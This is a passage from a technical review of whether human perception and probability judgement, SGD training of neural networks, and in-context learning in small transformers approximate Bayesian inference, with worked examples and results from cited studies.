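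*Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* explains that the same weights also give the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance. A system could therefore arrive at them by reducing its variability, without representing a posterior.

Ernst and Banks tested the prediction in 2002 by asking people to judge the size of objects from sight and touch. When they added noise to make vision less reliable, touch came to dominate the combined judgement, according to *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction*. Under the formula, if noise raises the standard deviation of vision from half to twice that of touch, the weight on vision should fall from 0.8 to 0.2. A fixed habit of trusting vision would not produce this shift. Ernst and Banks also tested for the predicted gain in precision when both cues were available. *Optimal visual–haptic integration with articulated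 tools* later applied this test to people handling virtual objects with tools.

This kind of test is demanding because experimenters can measure each standard deviation in trials with one cue and then predict performance with both, with nothing left to adjust. *Bayesian Alternation during Tactile Augmentation* cites other studies that reported near-optimal results when people combined vision and touch to judge shape, vision and hearing to locate objects, and the senses of body position and balance to track their own movement.

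A gain in precision is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because other rules can produce nearly the same precision. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (Allen and Goldreich, 2026) compared three rules on the same data: people might weight cues by reliability, use only the best cue, or average all the cues equally. Without looking, 34 people felt pairs of coin-like disks between thumb and index finger and judged which was larger. Their three cues were the distance between the fingers and how sharply the disk's edge pressed into each fingertip. Wearing thimbles left only the distance cue, and touching the disk with one finger left only that fingertip's cue.

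The table gives the precision each rule would produce for a person whose standard deviations are 3 mm for finger distance and 6 mm and 7 mm for the fingertips. It also gives the average radius this person would perceive for an oval object as wide as a disk of radius 13 mm but curved like a disk of radius 7 mm.

| Rule | Standard deviation (mm) | Perceived radius of the oval (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights by reliability | 2.5 | 11.2 |
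| Best cue only | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| Plain average | 3.2 | 9.0 |

The rules predict similar precision but very different judgments of the oval, where the cues conflict. In Allen and Goldreich's simulations, their analysis misclassified 516 of 1,000 simulated best-cue observers as optimal with ordinary disks, but only 157 with conflicting cues.

The human results followed the same pattern. With ordinary coin-sized disks, the optimal rule best described eight of 12 people, but its average probability for those eight was only 0.56, compared with 0.37 for the best-cue rule. With smaller disks, which press more sharply into the skin, the optimal rule best described eight of 11 people, with an average probability of 0.61. With the ovals, it best described 10 of 11, with an average probability of 0.98.

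That is strong evidence against the two rival rules. It is weaker evidence that the weights were exactly right, because the comparison included no model with moderately wrong weights. In the two-cue example, someone who gave vision a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.8 would have a standard deviation of 0.92 mm instead of 0.89 mm, a difference that few experiments could detect. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* lists numerous cue-combination studies in which people gave one cue too much weight.

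### Biases in simple decisions

*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviews eight classes of failure, including misweighted cues, badly placed decision criteria, a poor balance between speed and accuracy, unsuitable confidence ratings, and perceptual illusions. The review found suboptimal behaviour in virtually every kind of perceptual task. Its benchmark is an observer who has Gaussian sensory noise, adopts the experimenter's prior and loss function, and applies the optimal decision rule. Some of the failures could therefore come from using a different prior or loss function. For example, people trying to detect a faint signal may treat a false alarm as worse than a miss because a false alarm feels like lying.

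Group averages can hide individual departures from Bayesian predictions. Rahnev and Denison re-analysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a grating tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, in four sessions of 480 trials each. Both tilts were equally common, so an unbiased observer should have given the two answers about equally often. In 57 of the 68 sessions, people favoured one answer significantly, whereas chance alone would produce three or four such sessions. People who favoured one answer in one session tended to favour it in the others. Because different people favoured different answers, the group average could still look close to optimal.

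Such a bias can be real and persistent yet barely reduce accuracy. Over 480 trials, a split of 55 to 45 is statistically significant. But an observer who would be right 75% of the time without bias would still be right 74.7% of the time with that split, assuming equal Gaussian noise for both tilts. A measure based on accuracy alone would therefore miss the bias.

Larger errors appear when one answer is correct more often than the other. The optimal observer then moves its criterion towards the rarer answer by

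$$\frac{\log(\text{prior odds})}{d'}$$

where $d'$ is the distance between the average signals for the two stimuli, in units of the noise, and the criterion is in the same units. If one stimulus is three times as common, the criterion should move by 0.55 when $d'$ is 2 but by 2.2 when $d'$ is 0.5. The prior should matter most when the evidence is weak. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025), people's criteria were further from the optimum at lower contrasts, and autistic and comparison participants did not differ in this respect. An observer who moved the criterion by the same amount at every contrast would show errors of this kind.

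Most experiments offer only two alternatives. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four experiments with more than two, and found that most of the information in the sensory signal was lost before the decision. A good fit in two-choice tasks may therefore overstate how closely everyday perception follows Bayesian predictions.

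### Reports of confidence

If people compute a posterior to make a decision, they could also use it to report how likely they are to be right. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, tested this idea with shapes tilted at different angles. In one of their tasks, both categories of shape centred on the horizontal, but one was narrow, with a standard deviation of 3°, and the other was wide, with a standard deviation of 12°. A shape close to horizontal probably belongs to the narrow category. How close it has to be depends on the sensory noise $\sigma$, because noise spreads out the measurements from both categories. The ideal observer chooses the narrow category when its measurement $x$ satisfies

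$$x^2 < \frac{(\sigma^2+\sigma_1^2)(\sigma^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}\,\log\frac{\sigma^2+\sigma_2^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the narrow and wide categories. The boundary lies at 5.2° with no noise, 8.3° when $\sigma$ is 5°, and 12.6° when $\sigma$ is 10°. An observer who ignores uncertainty would keep it in one place. But someone could also move it along a straight line from 5.2° to 12.6° as the noise increases, and would stay within one degree of the ideal throughout that range without calculating a posterior.

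Adler and Ma fitted models of all these kinds. Eleven people each gave 4,320 test responses, divided between this task and one with categories centred on −4° and +4°. For each response, they pressed one of eight buttons, each representing a category and a confidence level from one to four. The reliability of the image varied unpredictably from trial to trial. Participants received no feedback on individual test trials, so they could not learn how often each combination of angle and reliability led to a correct answer.

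Each model's score is the log likelihood of responses left out of the fitting, summed over the 11 people. A difference of more than 5 counts as very strong evidence.

| Better model | Worse model | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Ignores uncertainty | 2,265 | 498 to 4,253 |
| Linear boundaries | Bayesian with decision noise | 1,398 | 571 to 2,644 |
| Quadratic boundaries | Bayesian with decision noise | 1,167 | 858 to 2,698 |
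| Quadratic boundaries | Bayesian with decision noise and misjudged sensory noise | 362 | 162 to 602 |

People clearly took their uncertainty into account, but not quite in the way the Bayesian model requires. The standard Bayesian model fit the data worst at high reliabilities. Adding decision noise improved its score by 804, and allowing its observer to misjudge the sensory noise improved it by a further 1,310, but a quadratic rule still scored better.

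People deviate only modestly from the Bayesian model, though the evidence that they deviate is strong. Averaged over 47,520 responses, the linear model gave people's actual responses a probability about 3% higher than the Bayesian model with decision noise did. The quadratic model's advantage over the Bayesian model with misjudged sensory noise was under 1%.

Part of the linear model's advantage may come from asking people to rate their confidence. In a further experiment with only the narrow and wide categories, Adler and Ma fitted the category choices without the confidence ratings. The linear model's advantage fell to 117, with an interval from −76 to 436, so the two models were indistinguishable. In the main experiment, however, the linear model still had an advantage of 595 on choices alone. Adler and Ma regard the linear and quadratic rules mainly as descriptions of behaviour that serve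 as benchmarks for better-motivated models.

Results from related tasks vary. In *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration*, people judged whether line segments were aligned. They were less accurate than a Bayes-optimal observer with the same noise, and a linear rule also described their judgements better than the Bayesian model did. *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination* reports that when people judged whether several ellipses all had the same orientation, the optimal model described them well and outperformed rules based on differences between pairs. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* cites an experiment by Qamar and colleagues in which both monkeys and humans performed below the optimum in a fairly simple visual categorisation task.

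### Conservatism and neglected base rates

When researchers ask people directly for probabilities, they often find *conservatism*, a tendency to revise beliefs too little or give answers too close to one half. They also find *base-rate neglect*, in which people give too little weight to how common each possibility was before the evidence arrived.

The urn task from the first section distinguishes the two errors. Suppose urn A has a prior probability of 0.4 and contains 70% green marbles, while urn B contains 30%. After a green marble is drawn, the correct probability of urn A is 0.61. Someone who gave the marble only half its proper weight, on the log-odds scale, would say 0.50. Someone who ignored the base rate would say 0.70. The first error lowers the estimate here and the second raises it, so a person who made both could give a roughly correct answer by accident.

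In urn experiments, people give too little weight to the drawn marble, an error called conservatism. In the meta-analysis in the textbook chapter *The Bayesian brain*, the average weight on the prior is close enough to one, the Bayesian value, to ignore the difference. Conservatism is therefore the larger problem in these experiments. But the urn task states the base rates as numbers, which may make them harder to overlook than in ordinary life.

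When people estimate physical magnitudes such as length or duration, their answers drift towards the average of the values they have been seeing. A Bayesian observer does the same, because its prior acts like an extra cue centred on that average. The model also correctly predicts that this bias is stronger when the signal is noisier, as happens with shorter presentations, added noise or a delay before the answer. Some biases are in the opposite direction from the prior. When two objects have the same mass, people judge the smaller one to be heavier, although a prior that larger objects weigh more should make the larger one seem heavier. The chapter shows that Bayesian models can also produce such biases under certain assumptions about how the brain encodes magnitudes, so the direction of a bias is on its own a poor test of whether people follow a Bayesian model.

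### Conservatism from small samples

In Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, conservatism comes from a sensible correction for having little data. The model assumes that people judge how likely an event is by recalling or imagining a few cases, a form of the sampling in the previous section. If the event occurs in $S$ of $N$ cases, the model's estimate is

$$\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

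With $\beta = 1$, this is the coin forecast from the start of the report, with mental samples in place of tosses. If the person's underlying probability is $p$, then $S$ is $Np$ on average, and the mean estimate is

$$\frac{Np+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With five samples and $\beta = 1$, an event with a probability of 0.90 gets a mean estimate of 5.5/7, or 0.79, and an event with a probability of 0.05 gets 1.25/7, or 0.18. Both estimates are closer to one half than the true probabilities are. If all values of $p$ are equally common, the correction reduces the average squared error to 1/42, compared with 1/30 for someone who reports the raw proportion of samples.

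The drawback is that the estimates are incoherent. Suppose a random day is icy and frosty with probability 0.08, and icy but not frosty with probability 0.02, so it is icy with probability 0.10. The model's mean estimates of these three probabilities are 0.20, 0.16 and 0.21. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.36. The model can also produce the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the model, people draw fewer samples for conjunctions because each case takes more checking. If A has a probability of 0.05 and a person draws ten samples, the mean estimate is 0.125. If A and B together have a probability of 0.04 but the person draws only three samples, the mean estimate is 0.224.

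A rival explanation, the "probability theory plus noise" model of Costello and Watts, predicts the same averages for these judgements. It assumes that people report raw proportions but misread each remembered case with probability $d$. The mean estimate is $(1-2d)p + d$, which equals the sampler's when $d = \beta/(N+2\beta)$. Five samples with $\beta = 1$ therefore give the same mean estimate as misreading one memory in seven. Mean estimates also cannot determine $N$ and $\beta$ separately, since doubling both leaves the average unchanged.

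The models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In the noise model, people count both events, with errors in each count, and divide one count by the other. In the sampler, they imagine only icy days and apply the usual correction. Certain combinations of judgements should therefore average zero under the noise model but not under the sampler. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about two pairs of closely related weather descriptions, "icy" with "frosty" and "normal" with "typical". Seven of the eight combinations differed reliably from zero, in the directions the sampler predicted. When they fitted the models to each person's average answers, the sampler fitted best for 40 people, the noise model for 18, and raw proportions without noise for one.

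A second experiment, with 84 people and less closely related events, was less decisive. The sampler did best on the average answers of 52 people, but the key combinations were close to zero, as the noise model predicts. The sampler also predicted values too close to zero for this result to count against it.

The distributions of individual answers gave mixed results. The sampler fitted better when Zhu and colleagues limited both models to about 17 samples. When they allowed larger samples, the models performed about equally well in the first experiment, and the noise model fitted more people in the second. Rounding may have affected this comparison, because people who always answer in multiples of five or ten look more consistent than a small sample would allow. So there is fairly good evidence that probability judgements move towards one half in a regular way, but less evidence that a Bayesian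 correction is the cause. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, which applies the sampler to new data, similarly claims only that the model is sufficient to reproduce the results and acknowledges that it may not be necessary.

### When a simpler strategy is good enough

Exact inference can be a lot of work for little benefit. In *The complexity dividend*, Tavoni, Doi and colleagues (2019) studied this trade-off with sequences of noisy numbers scattered around a hidden average that occasionally jumps. The exact Bayesian solution considers every possible time since the last jump, so its workload grows with each observation. Simpler strategies combine two fixed memory spans, use only one, or remember nothing and blend the latest number with the long-run average. The simplest always answer with either the latest number or the long-run average.

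Tavoni and colleagues measured a strategy's complexity by the number of arithmetic and memory operations it needs for each prediction. Its excess error over the Bayesian solution fell as a power of complexity:

$$\frac{E - E_{\text{Bayes}}}{E_{\text{Bayes}}} \propto C^{-b}$$

Here $E$ is the strategy's mean squared error, $C$ is its complexity, and $b$ depends on the noise and on how often the average jumps. If $b$ were 1, doubling the complexity would cut an excess error of 40% to 20%, and doubling it again would cut it only to 10%.

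In most of the simulated conditions, a very simple strategy came within 10% of the Bayesian error. The reason is easiest to see with a single observation, which should get a weight of $1/(1+R^2)$ against the long-run average, where $R$ is the noise divided by the spread of the hidden averages. At $R = 0.01$, the weight is almost exactly 1, so repeating the latest number works well. At $R = 4$, it is 0.06, so the latest number adds little to the long-run average. Elaborate strategies were worth the added complexity only when noise was intermediate and jumps were infrequent.

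To see whether people adjust their effort accordingly, Tavoni and colleagues asked them to estimate the hidden average under six conditions. One group faced three levels of noise, and another faced three rates at which the average jumped. From the answers, the researchers estimated how far back each person's memory reached and how flexibly that span changed after a jump. Both measures varied across conditions as the theory predicted. Some departures from exact inference may therefore be reasonable ways to save effort. Near-optimal performance in very easy or very noisy conditions is also weak evidence that people use Bayesian inference, because simple rules perform almost as well there.

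This account assumes that people choose the best strategy available at a given level of complexity. Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022) question that assumption in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*. More complex strategies normally have less systematic error but are more sensitive to chance. This relationship can reverse when people use strategies that are suboptimal for their complexity.

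People do not always use the simpler method of picking the best-fitting explanation, even when an experimenter asks them to. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer simple explanations as Bayesian inference requires. For example, if a coin gives seven heads and three tails in a given order, a bias of exactly 0.7 explains the data 2.3 times as well as a fair coin. But a Bayesian who does not know the bias has to average over all its possible values, most of which fit worse. With a uniform prior, the fair coin then explains the data 1.3 times as well as the biased one. Unlike picking the best-fitting value, averaging penalises the more flexible explanation.

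In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, people tended towards the Bayesian answer even when their instructions called for the best-fitting one. Artificial networks could learn either strategy, depending on their training. Piasini and colleagues argue that the human preference reflects integration over the possible explanations, because noisy perception or random choice could not have produced it. A reviewer of the paper was less sure, since the penalty for complexity may be hard to calculate and people are unlikely to work it out explicitly. If so, they must reach a similar preference by an easier method.

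## Is training a neural network a form of approximate Bayesian inference?

Gradient descent might give networks the same preference for simple explanations that Bayesian averaging produces. The log-loss argument in the second section was about what a trained network computes from its input while its weights stay fixed. The claim here is that training itself reaches each solution with roughly the probability that a Bayesian posterior assigns to it.

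### Posteriors over weights and over functions

A network with weights $w$ gives the training data $D$ a probability $p(D \mid w)$. Add a prior over the weights, usually a Gaussian centred on zero, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior over weights. The Bayesian forecast of the label $y$ for a new input $x$ averages over that posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w), \qquad p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

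Ordinary training is closer to this than it looks. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, point out that the usual loss for $N$ training examples is the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant and a factor of $N$:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\log p(D \mid w) - \frac{1}{N}\log p(w)$$

The left-hand term is the average log loss on the training data. With a Gaussian prior, the other term is a penalty on large weights, which many practitioners add anyway. Griffiths and colleagues note that squared error can similarly be read as the log likelihood of outputs with Gaussian noise. The posterior therefore peaks at the weights with the lowest loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples and returns one setting of the weights, but the forecast depends on the whole posterior.

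The peak can also be misleading, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The posterior probability of a function is the total probability of all the weights that produce it. Suppose a network has a single weight, whose posterior density is 5 on an interval of length 0.04 and 1 on another of length 0.8. If the two intervals produce different functions, one each, the function at the peak has a posterior probability of only 0.2, while the other has 0.8. Since behaviour depends only on the function, the posterior over functions is more useful to compare with training.

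Even if SGD sampled perfectly from this posterior, each trained network would be a single sample. We could therefore see the posterior only by looking across many training runs, as with the one-sample responders in the second section.

### Noise around a minimum

If the learning rate stays constant, SGD's weights approach a minimum and then jitter around it, because the gradient differs a little from batch to batch. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) worked out when the distribution of these weights matches a posterior.

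The argument is easiest to follow with one weight. Let $\theta$ be its distance from the minimum, and let the average loss nearby be $\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. A batch of $S$ examples gives a gradient of $a\theta$ plus noise with variance $c/S$, and a step with learning rate $\epsilon$ is

$$\theta' = \theta - \epsilon\,(a\theta + \text{noise})$$

For small steps, the pull towards the minimum removes a fraction $2\epsilon a$ of the variance, and the noise adds $\epsilon^2 c/S$. The two effects balance when

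$$\text{variance of SGD} = \frac{\epsilon c}{2aS}, \qquad \text{variance of the posterior} = \frac{1}{aN}$$

The posterior variance is calculated from the total loss, which is $N$ times the average loss. The two variances are equal when $\epsilon = 2S/(Nc)$, regardless of the curvature. With 10,000 examples, batches of 100 and $c = 1$, they are equal at a learning rate of 0.02. If $a = 1$ as well, both standard deviations are 0.01.

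This derivation assumes that the noise isGaussian, that its covariance is constant throughout the region SGD explores, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction. With more than one weight, a single learning rate generally can't match the posterior variance in every direction, because the amount of noise differs between directions. For example, if the noise variances are 1 and 9 in two directions that line up with the curvature, the learning rate that minimises the KL divergence from the posterior gives SGD 0.2 times the posterior variance in the quieter direction and 1.8 times in the noisier one. If the assumptions hold, replacing the learning rate with a matrix proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance removes this error completely.

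Mandt and colleagues measured the remaining divergence on three regression problems:

| Learning rates | Wine quality | Skin segmentation | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all weights | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1,000.9 |
| One per weight | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| Full matrix | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |

The protein data have only eight features, so a divergence of 1,000 realistically means that SGD's variance was hundreds of times too large in at least one direction. Plain SGD can be a very poor sampler even for linear regression. Its distribution has the wrong shape even when the statistical model is correct and data are plentiful, because the noise covariance then equals the curvature. This makes SGD spread equally in all directions, whereas the posterior is wider where the curvature is low.

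The assumptions fit deep networks even less well. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate during training, which shrinks the jitter towards zero. Deep networks also have flat directions, in which the weights can change without affecting any output on the training data. The gradient of every example is zero in such a direction, so neither pull nor noise moves the weights along it, while the posterior spreads out as far as the prior allows. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from a posterior, possibly a sharpened or flattened one, if its noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. Langevin sampling, which *MCMC* (2025) contrasts with SGD, gets closer to this condition by adding noise to each update.

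### Random starting points

Trained networks vary partly because of batch noise, but also because they start from random weights. In directions where the loss is flat, training leaves the starting values unchanged.

In a linear model, running gradient descent from weights drawn from the prior can be enough to produce exact posterior samples. Take two weights with independent standard Gaussian priors and one noise-free observation, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so it moves their sum to 1 and leaves their difference unchanged. Across runs, the difference keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance of 2. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because the difference is independent of the sum under the prior. The final weights from many runs therefore follow the posterior, even without batch noise.

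Deep networks are not linear, so whether anything similar holds for them has to be tested empirically. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) did this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by comparing how often training finds a given function with how often random weights yield it, counting only random weights that fit the training data perfectly.

Suppose that only two functions fit the data, and that random weights produce them with probabilities of $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-20}$. Because both fit equally well, the data don't change their ratio, and a Bayesian sampler finds them at a ratio of 1,024 to 1. If SGD behaves the same way, about one in 1,025 trained networks should compute the rarer function, compared with about half if SGD favors neither function.

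In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate even from odd handwritten digits. They trained it on 10,000 images until it classified all of them correctly, then repeated the training a million times from new random weights. They defined the function each trained network computed by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions.

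Random weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so nobody could estimate the Bayesian frequencies by drawing weights and keeping only those that fit. Mingard and colleagues instead used the fact that the outputs of a network with random weights approach a Gaussian process as the network's width goes to infinity. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and Bayes' rule gives a closed formula for its posterior when the noise is Gaussian. They took a million samples from this posterior and converted the outputs to labels. The comparison therefore uses an approximation to the Bayesian network, with a Gaussian likelihood in place of the requirement of a perfect fit.

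The probabilities under SGD and Bayesian sampling agreed closely. For the most frequent functions, they typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of $10^{-30}$. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the total under either method.

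Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for clothing images, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere, and for convolutional and recurrent networks. In many of these comparisons they trained with cross-entropy (log loss), which required a further approximation in the Bayesian calculation, and the match was less close. They conclude that the preference for functions that generalise well is mostly present in the random network before training starts.

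A factor of ten is a reasonable tolerance for that conclusion, since the probabilities of functions that fit the data can vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it is generous for a claim about uncertainty. In the example with two functions, anything from 1 to about 100 rare outcomes in 10,250 runs would count as agreement. A function defined on 100 images also does not determine a network's behaviour on other images, and doubling the number of test images would roughly square the number of runs required. The definition covers only networks that fit their training data perfectly, which language models do not.

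### What the optimiser adds

The posterior does not depend on the batch size, so the results of sampling from it shouldn't either. Mingard and colleagues trained the digit network with Adam, a common variant of SGD, and got an average test error of 1.13% with batches of 32 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate with the larger batches reduced the error to 2.14%. When they trained on squared error instead, larger batches improved generalisation. Different optimisers also produced measurably different distributions over functions.

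Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order because all the distributions still correlate with the posterior. That is fair if the question is why networks generalise at all. But an error rate that more than doubles matters to anyone using the network, and the posterior cannot predict that increase.

Incorrect labels cause a larger problem. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the average test error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. SGD still found nearly all the functions that the posterior favoured, but only 24.3% of its runs ended in a function that the Gaussian process also produced.

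Their explanation for the usual agreement also predicts this failure. A function that takes up an enormous volume of weight space probably also has a large *basin of attraction*, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. When volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, basin sizes should roughly follow them. Random labels make the volumes less unequal, so the details of the optimiser matter more. On this account, the match between SGD and Bayesian inference depends on the combination of network and data, so finding it in some combinations does not guarantee it in new ones.

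### Sharpened posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues objected instead that the true posterior may not predict well. They raised the posterior to the power $1/T$ and varied the *temperature* $T$. A temperature below one produces a "cold" posterior, which is sharper than the one Bayes' rule gives. For the coin, setting $T = 0.1$ counts every toss ten times, so seven heads and three tails become 70 and 30.

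They sampled the weights of a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and of a recurrent network that classified film reviews. For the images, temperatures below 0.1 gave clearly better predictions than the true posterior at $T = 1$. For the reviews, the best temperatures were about 0.01 to 0.2. In both cases, a single network trained with SGD also predicted better than the true posterior.

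That last result helps test whether SGD samples from the posterior. Suppose two posterior samples give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average, 0.7, has a log loss of 0.36, while their individual losses average 0.40. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged forecast never has a higher log loss than the samples have on average. So if typical SGD networks have a lower log loss than the forecast averaged over the posterior, they cannot be typical samples from that posterior.

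However, the comparison was not entirely even. Wenzel and colleagues tuned SGD separately for the images, and for the reviews they reported the best test-set result it reached at any point during training.

They also checked several explanations for the advantage of cold posteriors. Changing the batch size did not remove it, and their sampler agreed with a more exact method on small artificial problems. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because networks with weights drawn from it tended to assign nearly all images to the same few classes. But changing the width of the prior did not fix the problem.

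In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to sample the posterior accurately with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method simulates a particle moving over the posterior, and would visit weights in the right proportions if it ran for long enough. On CIFAR-10 it took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The resulting posterior, at $T = 1$, predicted better than SGD on both images and reviews. It also predicted better than an ensemble of 50 networks trained separately with SGD.

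Izmailov and colleagues trace most of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. The likelihood does not account for the extra evidence in these copies, so a sharper posterior may be a reasonable correction. When Izmailov and colleagues switched augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. The two groups disagree about one of the original experiments, in which Wenzel and colleagues had also removed augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues thought the effect remained, though they called the experiment slightly inconclusive, but Izmailov and colleagues describe the performance at $T = 1$ as nearly optimal.

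Augmentation cannot explain the result for film reviews, where it did not complicate the likelihood. On that task, Izmailov and colleagues used a different sampler and a much narrower prior, with a variance of 1/40 instead of 1, and found that $T = 1$ gave the best predictions. Their sampler was also imperfect, since separate runs mostly agreed in their predictions but not in all of their weights.

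The better sampling showed that the posterior performs well on ordinary test images, but it also gave clearer evidence that SGD networks are not typical draws from it. Individual posterior samples were much less robust than SGD networks to many of the image corruptions tested, which included noise and blur. Under severe corruption, a single SGD network outperformed even the average over all the posterior samples. The forecasts of SGD ensembles still differed from the posterior's, but they were about as close to it as those from standard Langevin sampling, and closer than those from a common Gaussian approximation. Training many networks and combining their forecasts is therefore a reasonable approximation to Bayesian forecasting by the field's standards, though those standards are not very strict.

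### Singular learning theory

The calculation by Mandt and colleagues needs a loss that curves upwards in every direction, and deep networks break this rule. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, for example, its incoming weights have no effect on the output. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind, describes how the posterior behaves without the assumption. Its central result is that after $n$ examples the posterior mass near a minimum with average loss $L$ is roughly proportional to

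$$e^{-nL}\, n^{-\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the required fit gets tighter. It equals half the number of weights if the model is regular and can be much smaller if the model is singular.

Consider a network with one weight and two minima, where the prior density is the same. Near the sharp minimum the loss rises as the square of the distance $u$, and near the flat minimum it rises as the fourth power. The masses around them are

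$$\int e^{-nu^2}du \approx 1.77\,n^{-1/2}, \qquad \int e^{-nu^4}du \approx 1.81\,n^{-1/4}$$

so the learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. If both minima fit equally well, the posterior favours the flat one by about 10 to 1 after 10,000 examples and by about 100 to 1 after 100 million.

If the sharp minimum fits slightly better, by 0.0001 nats per example, the posterior odds are still 3.8 to 1 in favour of the flat minimum after 10,000 examples, but about 1,200 to 1 in favour of the sharp one after 100,000. The posterior switches abruptly because the small advantage in fit grows in proportion to $n$, while the advantage in volume grows much more slowly.

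Gradient descent without noise moves downhill from wherever it starts, so if 60% of starting points lie in the flat minimum's basin, 60% of runs end there. As long as the average loss keeps its shape, this share stays the same when the number of examples grows from 10,000 to 100,000, but the posterior probability of the flat minimum falls from 79% to less than 0.1%. Batch noise could carry some runs across the barrier, but how many would depend on the strength of the noise, the height of the barrier and the length of training, none of which appears in Bayes' rule.

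The correlation that Mingard and colleagues found is compatible with this example. Their digit data favoured a few functions by such enormous factors that a basin's width and its volume near the bottom could easily be correlated. When two solutions are more evenly matched, the posterior can shift from one to the other as data accumulate, while gradient descent stays at the solution it happened to reach.

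## Do trained transformers predict as a Bayesian would?

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given four English words with their French translations and then a fifth English word, it will usually translate the fifth. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Most language models are *transformers*, networks in which each position of the input gathers information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. If a transformer reached the lowest possible log loss in training, its forecasts would equal the posterior predictive, as the second section showed.

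Researchers cannot measure how closely a trained transformer's predictions match a Bayesian's on ordinary text, because they don't know the probabilities behind the text and so cannot calculate the posterior. The transformer might also predict well because its training data contained a similar passage. Researchers therefore train small transformers on sequences they generate themselves, using a process simple enough that they can calculate the exact posterior after every observation.

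The second section split log loss into an unavoidable part and a part that measures the distance from the Bayesian forecast. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a network's expected squared error in the same way:

$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}$$

The Bayes gap is the squared distance between the network's forecast and the Bayesian one. After seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior variance of the coin's bias is 0.0171, which is the expected squared error of the Bayesian forecast. A network that forecasts 0.70 instead of 8/12 has a Bayes gap of 0.0011, so about 94% of its expected squared error would remain even if its forecast were Bayesian.

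Wakayama and Suzuki also prove an upper limit on the gap. Apart from a term for what the network cannot represent, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit falls roughly as $m/(pN) + 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training sequences, $p$ is their length and $m$ is the number of features the network computes. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers a simplified transformer that attends equally to every example and assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest error on the training data. The evidence for ordinary transformers comes from experiments.

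### Hidden mappings and hidden states

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested transformers with two to three million weights on tasks of this kind, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. In one task, each sequence shows the pairs of a hidden, random one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols, one pair at a time. The network sees an input symbol and must predict its output. Since no two inputs share an output, the Bayesian forecast gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared.

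The uncertainty of such a forecast can be expressed as its entropy, which is $\log_2 m$ bits for $m$ equally likely options. With $V$ symbols, the entropy before the $k$-th output is

$$H(k) = \log_2(V - k + 1)$$

The entropy therefore falls in larger steps as fewer outputs remain. With 20 symbols, it falls from 4.32 to 4.25 bits after the first pair, but by 0.58 bits when the number of remaining outputs drops from three to two.

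The transformer's entropy differed from the staircase by 0.003 bits on average over 2,000 new mappings. Different forecasts can have the same entropy, as 90% heads and 10% heads do, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full forecasts and found a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats.

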